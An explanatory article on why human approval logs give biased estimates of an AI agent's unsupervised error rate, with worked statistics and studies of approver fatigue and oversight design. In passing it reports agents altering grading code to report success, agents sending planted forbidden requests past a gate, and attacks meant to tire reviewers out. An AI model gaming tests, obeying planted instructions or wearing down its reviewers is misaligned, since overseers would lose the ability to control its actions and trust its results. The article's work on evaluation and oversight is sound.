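# The selective labels problem in judging AI agents from human-approved action logs

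## What does an approval log record, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or issue refunds. In many organisations that use agents, the agent proposes an action and an approver, usually a person, allows, rewrites or blocks it. The approval log records the proposals, the decisions and the outcomes of the actions that ran. Managers often also use this log to decide whether the agent could do the same work with nobody checking.

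The log is incomplete for that second use, because an action that the approver blocked never happened and nobody knows what its effects would have been. Statisticians speak of selective labels when a past decision determined whether anyone observed a case's outcome. Banks have long had the same problem, since they learn whether an applicant repays only if they make the loan. With agents, the problem is to infer how the agent would do alone from a log in which the approver blocked some of its actions before they could have any consequences.

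### One supervised action

LangChain makes software for building agents, and its documentation describes the approval mechanism. The developer lists the tools that need review. When the model calls one of them, the software pauses the run, saves its state and waits for the approver's decision. If the approver approves the call, the tool runs with the arguments the agent supplied. If the approver edits the call, the tool runs with the changed arguments. If the approver rejects the call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the approver's feedback and continues. LangChain's examples are an email sent as drafted, an email sent after the approver changes the recipient, and a file deletion that the approver rejects.

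An approval request can look very plain. In an example from Microsoft, an agent that looks after cloud services reports that an application is slow because it is using too much memory. The agent proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows the approver two buttons, Approve and Deny.

The approver can also be a second AI model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex took a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The four safer routes presumably had outcomes, but those outcomes came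 from different actions than the ones the reviewer had denied.

Let A be the action the agent proposes, and let D be the approver's decision to approve, rewrite or block it. Let Y(A) be the outcome if A runs exactly as proposed, with Y(A) = 1 if it causes harm and Y(A) = 0 if it does not. Every proposal has a Y(A), whatever the approver decides, but a reader of the log can see it only when D = approve. After a block or a rewrite, together called interventions, Y(A) is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if A had run as proposed.

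When an approver blocks an action, the log has an obvious gap where the outcome would be. Rewrites are easier to misread, because the corrected action did run and the log may well hold its outcome. Suppose the agent proposes action A, a $900 refund to a customer who is owed $90. The approver changes it to action B, a $90 refund, which goes through and satisfies the customer. The log now contains Y(B) = 0, a good outcome, in the row for A, although Y(A) would have been 1, a bad one. Someone who judges the agent by counting completed refunds will credit it with the approver's correction.

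### What real logs hold

Real logging software makes this confusion easy. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can export two relevant kinds of event. The first records each permission decision as either "accept" or "reject". If the permission step changes a call's input and then lets it through, the decision is recorded as "accept". The second records the result of a tool call and exists only if the tool ran, so a rejected call has a decision event but no result event.

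An analyst can sometimes recover the difference. Both events carry the same identifier for the call, and with detailed logging switched on the decision event can hold the command as the agent proposed it while the result event holds the command that ran. For a shell command, comparing the two exposes the rewrite. With the detailed setting off, the commands are missing from both events and the comparison is impossible. LangChain's software has a similar blind spot: it attaches a metadata mark to the message that follows a rejection, but not to tool output that follows an approval or an edit. (In one of its two modes it does by default add a line of text telling the model that a reviewer replaced the call.)

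Claude Code events can record an "accept" for a call that nobody looked at. A user who answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule, and in interactive use later calls that match the rule run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code logs these calls as accepted too, under the source label "config", which also covers company policy and tools that are inherently safe. A user who dismisses the prompt without answering produces a "reject". Before counting anything, an analyst therefore has to separate approvers' decisions from entries that result from a rule or a dismissed prompt.

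The result event has a success field, but it records whether the tool worked, not whether the action did harm. A command that deletes the wrong folder without an error is recorded as a success. The harm may come to light days later, in a customer's complaint or a failed audit, and somebody has to connect it to the action. Guidance on audit trails does not always call for recording this. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of advice from Amazon's cloud business, tells customers to capture the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. That list serves its purpose of proving that oversight took place, but it does not include what happened afterwards.

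### A ledger of 10,000 proposals

To illustrate the size of the gap, suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and approvers review every one. They let 9,600 run unchanged, rewrite 300 and block 100. Of the 9,600, 48 turn out to be harmful. The example assumes that the organisation detects every harm an executed action causes and traces it to the right row of the log, which few real organisations could guarantee.

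| Decision (D) | Proposals | What ran | What the log holds about Y(A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 9,600 | The agent's action | 48 harmful, 9,552 harmless |
| Rewrite | 300 | The approver's version | Nothing |
| Block | 100 | Nothing | Nothing |

Anyone can compute the approved-action error rate from this log. It is the share of actions approved unchanged that turned out harmful, P(Y(A) = 1 | D = approve), and here it is 48 in 9,600, or 0.5 percent. The rate accurately describes how often this agent's proposals did harm when these approvers let them through, and an organisation that plans to keep its approvers may need to know little more.

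An organisation that plans to remove the approvers needs the unsupervised error rate, P(Y(A) = 1), which is the share of all proposed actions that would be harmful if each ran as proposed. This rate is (48 + h) / 10,000, where h is the number of harmful actions among the 400 that approvers stopped or changed. The log doesn't contain the outcomes those 400 actions would have had as proposed, so h can't be counted from it. Quoting 0.5 percent as the agent's error rate assumes that h is 2, which means that the proposals approvers stopped or changed would have been harmful just as often as the ones they let through.

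Even knowing h would not tell us the solo task failure rate, which is the share of whole tasks that would go wrong if the agent acted alone from start to finish. The other two rates count actions, not tasks. A task may take dozens of actions, and each one changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next. An early mistake might ruin the rest of the task, or the agent might notice and repair it. All 10,000 proposals in the ledger arose in situations where approvers had been correcting problems along the way, so even the unsupervised error rate describes only single actions proposed under supervision.

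Recording rewritten actions as accepted would distort the log further, because actions that needed correcting would improve the agent's record. Suppose the software files all 300 rewritten actions under "accept", and none of the approvers' versions did any harm. The acceptance rate then rises from 96 percent to 99 percent, and the apparent error rate falls to 48 in 9,900, just under 0.5 percent.

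### How approval history becomes permission

Published guidance already treats the acceptance rate as grounds for giving an agent more freedom. The clearest case is *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The framework sorts agents into four levels named after jobs. An Intern may only observe and report. A Junior recommends actions, and a human must approve each one. A Senior acts first and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal works autonomously within its domain. A Junior becomes eligible for promotion after four weeks with more than 95 percent of its recommendations accepted. The agent in the ledger, at 96 percent, would meet that standard.

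The framework gives the same promotion threshold, more than 95 percent, under two names. The description of the Junior level calls it a "recommendation acceptance rate", and the table of promotion criteria calls it "Recommendation/Action Accuracy". Acceptance describes D, while accuracy, on any ordinary reading, describes the action. The two coincide only if approvers accept all good actions and no others, and the log cannot show whether they do.

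Besides the acceptance rate, promotion to Senior depends on a vulnerability assessment, penetration testing, a configuration audit, a return-on-investment calculation, a period with no critical incidents, and sign-off from the technical owner, the security team and the business owner. The security tests are independent evidence because they do not rely on the approver's daily decisions. The clean incident record is weaker evidence than it seems because a human checks every action a Junior agent takes, so a month without incidents may be due as much to the human's checks as to the agent.

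The framework's example is a healthcare IT team that brought in an agent after a near miss with an over-privileged automated workflow. The agent spent two weeks in read-only mode, then four weeks proposing fixes for humans to approve. By the end of the first month, the team had approved more than 95 percent of its recommendations without modification. The team also measured incident rates and review effort, but the Cloud Security Alliance reports neither, and the approval rate is the only number it gives for the quality of the recommendations. *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which the Alliance released for open review in June 2026, covers building the framework into the Alliance's wider scheme for governing agents.

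Vendors give similar advice. Gloat's *Governed autonomy*, written for companies that use agents in personnel work, sets nearly the same threshold. A type of action could move up a level if managers approve at least 95 percent of the agent's recommendations for it without modification. The guidance also weighs how easily someone can undo the action, because being able to undo it limits the damage if the inference from approval is wrong. Microsoft gives no number but tells customers to start in a mode where the agent proposes and they approve, and to move to the autonomous mode "when you're confident in the pattern."

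AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a more elaborate design. Each agent has a trust score from 0 to 100, computed over its last 50 actions, which places it in one of four tiers, from read-only access to full access with audits after the fact. Operators' decisions cap the agent's safety score, so if they reject 30 percent of its proposals, the score cannot exceed 70. The design also inserts invented test cases with known right answers into a small share of live traffic, and it runs every new version of the agent against prepared cases, some of them adversarial, before release. The right answers to these cases are known whatever an approver decides, so the results are better evidence of how the agent would act alone than the rejection rate is.

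Users often extend an agent's permissions one command at a time. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* describes a built-in Claude Code skill that scans up to 50 recent sessions, counts which calls recur and proposes a list of them to run without a prompt. The list includes only read-only calls and leaves out any that would allow arbitrary code to run. Users are less careful on their own. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes. AWS calls such rules persistent trust grants and advises tying each one to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, because a rule without limits removes human oversight from a whole class of operations.

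### Why the log appeals

People have reason to rely on these records, because the usual alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored test tasks, and benchmark scores have well-known defects. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes many of them. Agents have found the answers to test problems online and have altered the grading code to report success. About half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a test of software repair, would not satisfy the people who maintain the software. Scores can also be too low. On a simulated airline service desk, faulty and ambiguous test tasks made the agents look much less reliable than they were.

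Kirgis and colleagues argue for reading the logs of benchmark runs to see what the agent did along the way, instead of looking only at the final score. An approval log offers the same detail about real tasks, which involve the organisation's own customers, files and servers in the proportions in which the work arrives, so nobody has to argue that performance on a test will carry over to the job. The log is also large, and it costs almost nothing extra because compliance staff want it anyway. In the OpenAI snapshot, manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions for every 10,000 actions, so a manager with months of approvals on file has good reason to ask whether they justify less oversight of the agent.

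However, real traffic contains few dangerous actions even before an approver reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues used real requests that users had approved to measure how often their reviewing model would let ordinary work through. To test whether it would stop dangerous actions, they used synthetic cases, because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

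## Why can't the approved actions stand in for the blocked ones?

The outcomes of the 9,600 proposals that approvers let through are probably a poor guide to how the 400 they stopped or changed would have turned out. Research on court, bank and hospital records, which are missing outcomes in the same way, explains why.

### Bail, loans and medical tests

The name "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), whose main example was bail. An American judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to predict whether that person will return to court. Nobody can check the prediction for a defendant who stays in jail, because a person in jail has no opportunity to miss a court date. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that jail also severely limits a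 person's ability to commit another crime, so the record doesn't show whether a jailed defendant would have committed one if released. Where the judge sets money bail, a defendant who cannot raise it may stay in jail, so the released defendants differ from the rest in wealth as well as in what the judge thought of them.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the lending version of the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning to decide on very small loans. If the model would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, he could check whether the borrower defaulted, but he had no outcome to check for loans the model would have approved and the officer had refused. An agent without its approver would run every action the approver stopped and hold back none that the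 approver let through, so it would differ from the approver only in cases where nobody observed the outcome.

Doctors decide which patients to test, so the records hold results only for those patients. An untested patient still either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test could find out. A refused loan, by contrast, has no repayment history to discover. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats these as two versions of the problem, one where the label exists but is hidden and one where it is created only on acceptance. A blocked action resembles the refused loan because its effects never happened, though some of the facts that would have determined those effects, such as whether a customer was owed money, may still be checkable.

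### What goes wrong, step by step

The unsupervised error rate is an average over the proposals that approvers let through and the ones they did not:

P(Y(A) = 1) = P(approve) × P(Y(A) = 1 | approve) + P(intervene) × P(Y(A) = 1 | intervene)

The log supplies every quantity on the right except the last. Using the approved-action error rate in its place assumes that the approver's decision was unrelated to whether the action was harmful. Approvers are supposed to pick out the harmful actions, so this assumption is unreasonable unless they decide at random. The better they do their job, the more the two rates differ and the less accurate the substitution is.

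A more careful analyst would compare blocked proposals with similar approved ones. Let X stand for everything the log records about a proposal, such as the tool, the amount and the customer's history. Statisticians say that outcomes are "missing at random" if, among proposals with the same X, the chance of approval does not depend on the outcome. Approval may still depend heavily on X. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that this condition holds for a lender that uses no information outside X, such as one that always follows the same scoring formula. The analyst can then estimate the outcomes of refused cases from accepted cases with the same X, if there are any.

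Suppose an agent proposes 800 small refunds and 200 large ones. Approvers let through 700 of the small refunds, of which 7 are harmful, and 100 of the large ones, of which 10 are harmful. The approved-action error rate is 17 in 800, or 2.1 percent. That is too low, because large refunds are harmful ten times as often and approvers blocked half of them. If the approvers' decisions were related to harm only through refund size, about 1 of the 100 blocked small refunds and about 10 of the 100 blocked large ones would have been harmful. Adding these to the 17 gives an adjusted estimate of 28 in 1,000, or 2.8 percent.

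The unadjusted figure can be much further off than that, even when the records are complete. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a lender made its decisions using only recorded facts. When they tested its scoring model on past accepted applicants, only about 1.4 percent of the loans the model would grant went bad. On a representative sample of new applicants, about 21 percent did.

Adjustment stops working when the approver knows something that the log lacks. Suppose the log shows two $90 refunds with the same stated reason (a parcel that never arrived) and the same customer history. The approver allows one, and it is harmless. She blocks the other because the customer has just told her by phone that the parcel turned up after all. An analyst looking for a match for the blocked refund will find the approved one, since their logged details are identical, and will conclude that the blocked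 refund would have been harmless too. The analyst therefore estimates that 0 of the 2 refunds are harmful, when the true number is 1. Even with 1,000 such pairs, the estimate would still be zero and the true share would still be half, because the phone call leads the approver to block the harmful refund in each pair, which leaves it with no outcome in the log.

Professional decision-makers routinely use information of this kind. Kozodoi and colleagues describe a lender whose staff turn down applicants with a court judgment against them, although the scoring formula does not include such judgments. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, give the examples of how much pain a patient is in and how sick the patient looks. According to Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, social workers consider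 what they hear on the phone when deciding whether to recommend an investigation. Someone approving an agent's actions may know that a colleague is about to retire a server, or that a customer has a history of disputes, without entering it in the approval box.

The analyst also can't test for the problem with the log alone. Liu and colleagues point out that the observed data can't show whether unrecorded influences exist, so the analyst has to learn that from people who know how the decisions were made. In the refund example, the log would be the same whether the approver had spoken to the customer or had blocked the refund on a whim. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way around this called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others.

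### Actions that approvers always block

Adjustment also needs approved cases that resemble the blocked ones, and there may be none. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this is normal under selective labels, even if the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant facing a murder charge may be ineligible for release before trial. A model that learns from observed outcomes estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = approve), the risk among approved cases of type X. If nobody approves cases of type X, there is no data for estimating that risk, and the model can only extrapolate from other types of case.

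An approval log could easily have the same gap. If approvers refuse every command that deletes a production database, the log may contain thousands of harmless file deletions but no deleted databases. It then fails the condition that every kind of case has some chance of selection, which statisticians call support, overlap or positivity. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates by assuming this condition and that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts. Where the decision-maker may have had information that isn't in the data, it offers only bounds.

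Automatic approvers can leave the outcomes of blocked actions permanently unknown. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers a predictive component that scores an AI system's possible actions, runs only those above a threshold and then learns from the results. If it scores a good action too low, the action never runs, so there is no outcome to correct the score. Adding randomness to the choice among actions above the threshold does not help, because actions below it still never run.

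De-Arteaga and colleagues address the problem by using the experts' judgment where outcomes are missing altogether. The analyst first builds a model that predicts the experts' decisions, which is possible because every case has a decision even if it has no outcome. Where the predicted chance of observing an outcome is very small (they used a cutoff of 5 percent), the analyst records the experts' decision as if it were the outcome. For an approval log, that would mean counting proposals as harmful if approvers almost always block them. The analyst then gives extra weight to observed cases of kinds that experts rarely let through, to make up for similar cases without outcomes. This weighting still assumes that the experts had no relevant unrecorded information.

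They tried the method on records from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 referrals and, for those investigated, included whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. On the real records, the extra labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because there were few calls that the workers were almost certain to dismiss. The researchers also made a partly artificial version of the data in which the workers' confident dismissals were always correct. On this version, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the dismissed calls, and testing it only on observed outcomes did not reveal the problem. Because the researchers made those dismissals correct by design, this test shows only that the method works when the experts are right.

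In a later and fuller paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. They propose a way to check whether apparent agreement reflects many experts or only one or two, which is useful when a single person decides each case, as in most approval logs. With agents, approvers might agree because company policy tells them to refuse all calls to outside services. Labelling all of those calls harmful would make the agent look worse than it is. A plain "reject" is also ambiguous, because it could mean denying a single action or ruling out an entire approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools let users distinguish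 between the two.

A lending study tested a cruder rule, which is to treat every refusal as correct. A Germany-based lender granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, so its repayment records include people it would normally have turned away. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) used these loans to compare ways of filling in the missing outcomes of refused applicants. The study scored each resulting model on how well it ranked bad loans above good ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labelling all refused applicants as bad raised the score slightly, from 0.730 to 0.733, when the test used accepted applicants, but lowered it from 0.801 to 0.680 on the unscored sample.

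### A gate in front of coding agents

A small experiment with coding agents combines several of these difficulties. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether a page of written rules stops agents from doing forbidden things. He gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) small programming jobs that might tempt them to make a forbidden request, such as using a service address marked as off limits or obeying an instruction planted in the project's files to send a secret token somewhere. All requests went to a mock service that he had built. In 90 runs, half with the rules and half without, a simple filter in front of the service, called a gate, blocked and logged any request on a fixed list of forbidden ones.

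No forbidden request was completed in those 90 runs, a result Dhuri describes as "zero by construction". Someone who saw only the completed requests would think all three agents had behaved perfectly. The gate's log records attempted forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 runs. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, which sent 11 such requests in total, 7 of them in a single run.

It is not known how often the agents would have succeeded without the gate. Dhuri had planned to do these runs twice, once with the gate and once without, but an error in his script put the gate in front of all of them. Statistical adjustment cannot recover the missing result, because the gate stopped everything on its list and left no completed forbidden requests for comparison. The nearest evidence is a set of 45 runs without a gate, in which the agents had a neutral file in place of the rules. The same kinds of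 request reached the service in 7 of them. These runs are a poor substitute because the agents had different instructions and there were only 15 runs for each type of temptation, fewer than the 20 that Dhuri had set in advance as the minimum for any verdict. An agent that hits the gate also receives a message naming the gate, and may keep trying or give up as a result, so the counts are comparable only up to the first forbidden request.

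The seven runs still help show how strongly a blocked attempt indicates harm. In three of them, the service itself refused the request. In another, the agent contacted the planted address but did not send the token. Only the remaining three met the study's definition of crossing a boundary. A reader could not have made all of these distinctions from the gate's log, because the gate recorded the type and address of each request but not its contents.

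### Which way the log misleads

The approved-action error rate is lower than the unsupervised error rate if the proposals that approvers stopped or changed would have done harm more often than the ones they let through. In the ledger of 10,000 proposals, the two rates are equal if 2 of the 400 stopped or changed proposals were harmful, and approvers with any skill should have caught more than that. If they caught 100, the unsupervised error rate is 148 in 10,000, or about 1.5 percent, three times the approved-action rate. If they caught none, it is 0.48 percent instead of 0.5. When the approved-action error rate is this low, it can be far below the unsupervised rate but only slightly above it.

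Rejected loan applicants also appear riskier than accepted ones. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses mortgage applicants' other debts in place of the missing outcomes, and finds that rejected applicants defaulted on those debts more often. At the lender that granted loans without scoring, 39 percent of normally accepted loans went bad, compared with 66 percent in the unscored sample. Selection cannot explain the whole difference. The lender had accepted 39,579 applications and rejected 18,047, so even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall rate would have been only 58 percent. The unscored loans must also have differed in some other way, perhaps because the lender made them at a different time.

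In medical testing the bias tends to run in the opposite direction, because doctors order tests for the patients they are worried about, whereas approvers let through the actions they are not worried about. Balachandar and colleagues studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, about half of whom had a mammogram within ten years. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3 percent of the women who had a mammogram. The researchers used published cancer statistics to estimate a rate of 2 percent for the whole group, which implies about 1 percent among the women without a mammogram.

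Supervision can also make an agent look safer than it is, even when approvers aren't selective about which actions they allow. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that when a social worker visits a family to investigate a report, the visit may itself reduce the risk to the child. Similarly, an approver who allows a change to a database might take a backup first and watch while it runs. The log then shows a harmless outcome for an action that could have done damage unsupervised.

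Approved actions can have a higher error rate than the agent's proposals as a whole if approvers are bad at telling which proposals are dangerous. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are harmful. The approvers block 200 harmless ones because the commands look unfamiliar, and let all 20 harmful ones through because they look routine. The error rate among approved actions is 20 in 800, or 2.5 percent, although the agent's unsupervised error rate is 2 percent. This is plausible when people approve requests all day. *Let the Agent Do It?* advises designers of permission systems to allow for the possibility that repeated approval reflects fatigue.

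Approvers can also cause harm that is then attributed to the agent. If an approver refuses an agent's proposal to restart a failing application, the application may crash, and whoever writes the incident report may blame the agent. Harm from an approver's rewrite can also be recorded as the agent's error. Suppose the software again files all 300 rewrites in the ledger as accepted, but 60 of them do harm. The apparent error rate is then 108 in 9,900, or 1.1 percent. If the agent's original versions would all have been harmless, and 20 of the 100 blocked actions would have been harmful, the unsupervised error rate is only 68 in 10,000, or about 0.7 percent. An analyst who can identify the rewritten rows should leave their outcomes, good or bad, out of the agent's record.

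## Does the share of blocked actions measure the agent's error rate?

The share of blocked actions measures how often approvers reject the agent's proposals, which may differ from how often the agent is wrong. Because an approval log holds a decision for every proposal, some methods count each block as an error by the agent. If approvers block 3 percent of an agent's proposals, its error rate is then taken to be 3 percent. AWS's trust score, which has a cap tied to the rejection rate, works roughly like this.

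Approvers make mistakes too. They approve some harmful actions, which makes the agent's error rate look lower than it is, and block some harmless ones, which makes it look higher. The share of blocked actions equals the agent's error rate only if the two kinds of mistake happen to be equal in number.

### From the block rate to the harmful share

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of which would do harm. The approver blocks 30 of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 19 of the 950 harmless ones. The block rate is 4.9 percent, close to the true error rate of 5 percent, because the 19 mistaken blocks nearly offset the 20 harmful actions she missed. Now suppose the agent improves until only 10 actions in 1,000 are harmful, while the approver is as accurate as before. She blocks 6 of the 10 harmful actions and about 20 of the 990 harmless ones, so the block rate is 2.6 percent. The error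 rate has fallen by four fifths, but the block rate has fallen by only about half.

The general relation is:

block rate = (detection rate × harmful share) + (false-block rate × harmless share)

In symbols, b = s·r + f·(1 − r). Here b is the share of proposals that approvers block or rewrite, and r is the unsupervised error rate. The detection rate s is the share of harmful proposals that approvers stop or change, and the false-block rate f is the share of harmless ones. Collecting the terms in r gives b = f + r·(s − f), and therefore:

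r = (b − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.049 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) gives the true 5 percent. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. An approver is like such a test, with a block as the positive result.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, a rapid test of this kind detected 94.1 percent of infections and gave a false positive for 3.1 percent of uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4 percent. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the false-positive rate came from only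 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

The formula cannot be used if approvers block harmful and harmless actions equally often, because the block rate is then the same however many harmful actions the agent proposes. It can also return a share below zero or above 100 percent, which means the assumed rates cannot be right for the data. Edwards and colleagues think the biggest obstacle to using it is the lack of good information about the two rates, which must hold in the setting where the analyst applies them. An approval log doesn't provide either rate, because calculating them requires knowing which blocked actions were harmful.

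### Anthropic's tester study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a block rate and a detection rate, but measures them on different people. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts and reject 3 percent. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put approvals at 93 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether users are reading the prompts, because a safe agent and an inattentive user would produce the same 97 percent.

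To measure attention directly, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent.

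Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI classifier replaces the human approver. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that the testers had blocked. That leaves 110 commands that neither blocked.

The vendor planted the commands, so it knew that every one was dangerous, which nobody can know from reading an ordinary log. The study is therefore good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a prompt, and that the classifier was much better at catching these particular commands. It is weaker evidence of how often developers miss dangers in their own work. A tester has little to lose if a command wipes a disposable test environment, so she may approve things that she would refuse on her own laptop. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted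 commands were blatant, while ordinary harmful actions may be much harder to spot. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Working the numbers

The estimated share of harmful actions depends heavily on the false-block rate, which Anthropic does not give for the testers. With a 3 percent rejection rate and a 13.6 percent detection rate, the harmful share is 0.03 / 0.136, or 22 percent, if users never reject a harmless action. If they reject 2.9 percent of harmless actions, the share is (0.03 − 0.029) / (0.136 − 0.029), or about 0.9 percent. The table gives the harmful share for other combinations, all with 3 percent of proposals blocked.

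| Detection rate | No harmless actions blocked | 1% blocked | 2% blocked | 2.9% blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60% | 50% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 13.6% | 22% | 16% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

When the false-block rate is close to the block rate, small changes in it greatly alter the estimated harmful share. At a detection rate of 13.6 percent, lowering the false-block rate from 2.9 to 2.8 percent doubles the estimate to 1.9 percent. No organisation is likely to know its approvers' false-block rate that precisely.

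The outcomes of approved actions can rule out some of these combinations. The predictive values in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* imply that the error rate among approved actions is (1 − s)·r / (1 − b). If the harmful share were 22 percent, about 20 percent of approved actions would be harmful, and users would surely have noticed. If the harmful share were 0.9 percent, 0.8 percent of approved actions would be harmful. Most rejections therefore probably have little to do with danger, since a user may just want the agent to try another approach.

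An analyst can also estimate the error rate without the false-block rate, by starting from the harmful actions that were approved. In the ledger of 10,000 proposals, the approvers let through 48 harmful actions. If they detect 60 percent of harmful actions, those 48 are the remaining 40 percent, so the agent proposed 120 harmful actions and its unsupervised error rate is 1.2 percent. This method still requires a detection rate, and it assumes that somebody has found every harm among the approved actions.

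### Why a detection rate doesn't travel

The 13.6 percent comes from testers facing planted commands, while the 3 percent comes from users doing their own work. Applying one figure to the other assumes both groups spot harm at the same rate, but other experiments have found very different rates.

In one part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 participants from outside the software industry approved or denied every action of an agent running errands over a simulated day. Of the 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance unasked. Participants blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and 5.9 percent of the necessary ones. They therefore blocked about 27 percent of all actions, although 39 percent were overreach.

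With Yan's own two rates, the correction necessarily recovers the 39 percent exactly. Replacing the 59.6 percent with Anthropic's 13.6 percent gives a harmful share of 271 percent, which is impossible. A smaller mismatch would produce a wrong answer that looked reasonable.

Even within Yan's study, detection depended on the action. Participants blocked the agent 79 percent of the time when it tried to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12 percent of the time when it tried to call the airport, unasked, to confirm a flight. An agent that overreached mainly by making phone calls would therefore have a low block rate. Some participants may have welcomed the call, though, so the error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found only moderate agreement among reviewers who judged whether each of 125 agent actions was risky. Their agreement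 score was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two organisations with the same log could reasonably disagree about the agent's error rate.

The block rate also depends on the design of the approval prompt. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 proposals to judge, half of them unsafe. Volunteers with a conventional prompt approved 55 percent of the unsafe proposals and blocked 8 percent of the safe ones. Those with the fullest display, which restated the user's original restrictions and connected the pending action to earlier steps, approved 24 percent of the unsafe proposals and blocked 14 percent of the safe ones. The overall block rate was therefore 45 percent with the fullest display and 27 percent with the conventional prompt,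 although half the proposals were unsafe in both groups. A manager who judged the agent by its block rate would think it had become worse after switching to the better screen.

Usually, far fewer than half of proposals are unsafe. If only 1 percent were unsafe and people behaved as they did with the conventional prompt, they would block almost 9 percent of proposals, and about 95 percent of those would be harmless.

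### Approvers get tired

The detection rate can also fall while the agent and the prompt stay the same. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Suppose that throughout a session, 10 percent of an agent's proposals are harmful and approvers block 1 percent of the harmless ones. The drop in detection would reduce the block rate from 2.6 to 1.4 percent, even though the agent proposed harmful actions just as often.

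Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same person over time. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Still, approval fatigue, in which people stop examining what they approve, is a familiar problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability. It also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down, which would leave them least able to detect harmful actions when the danger was greatest.

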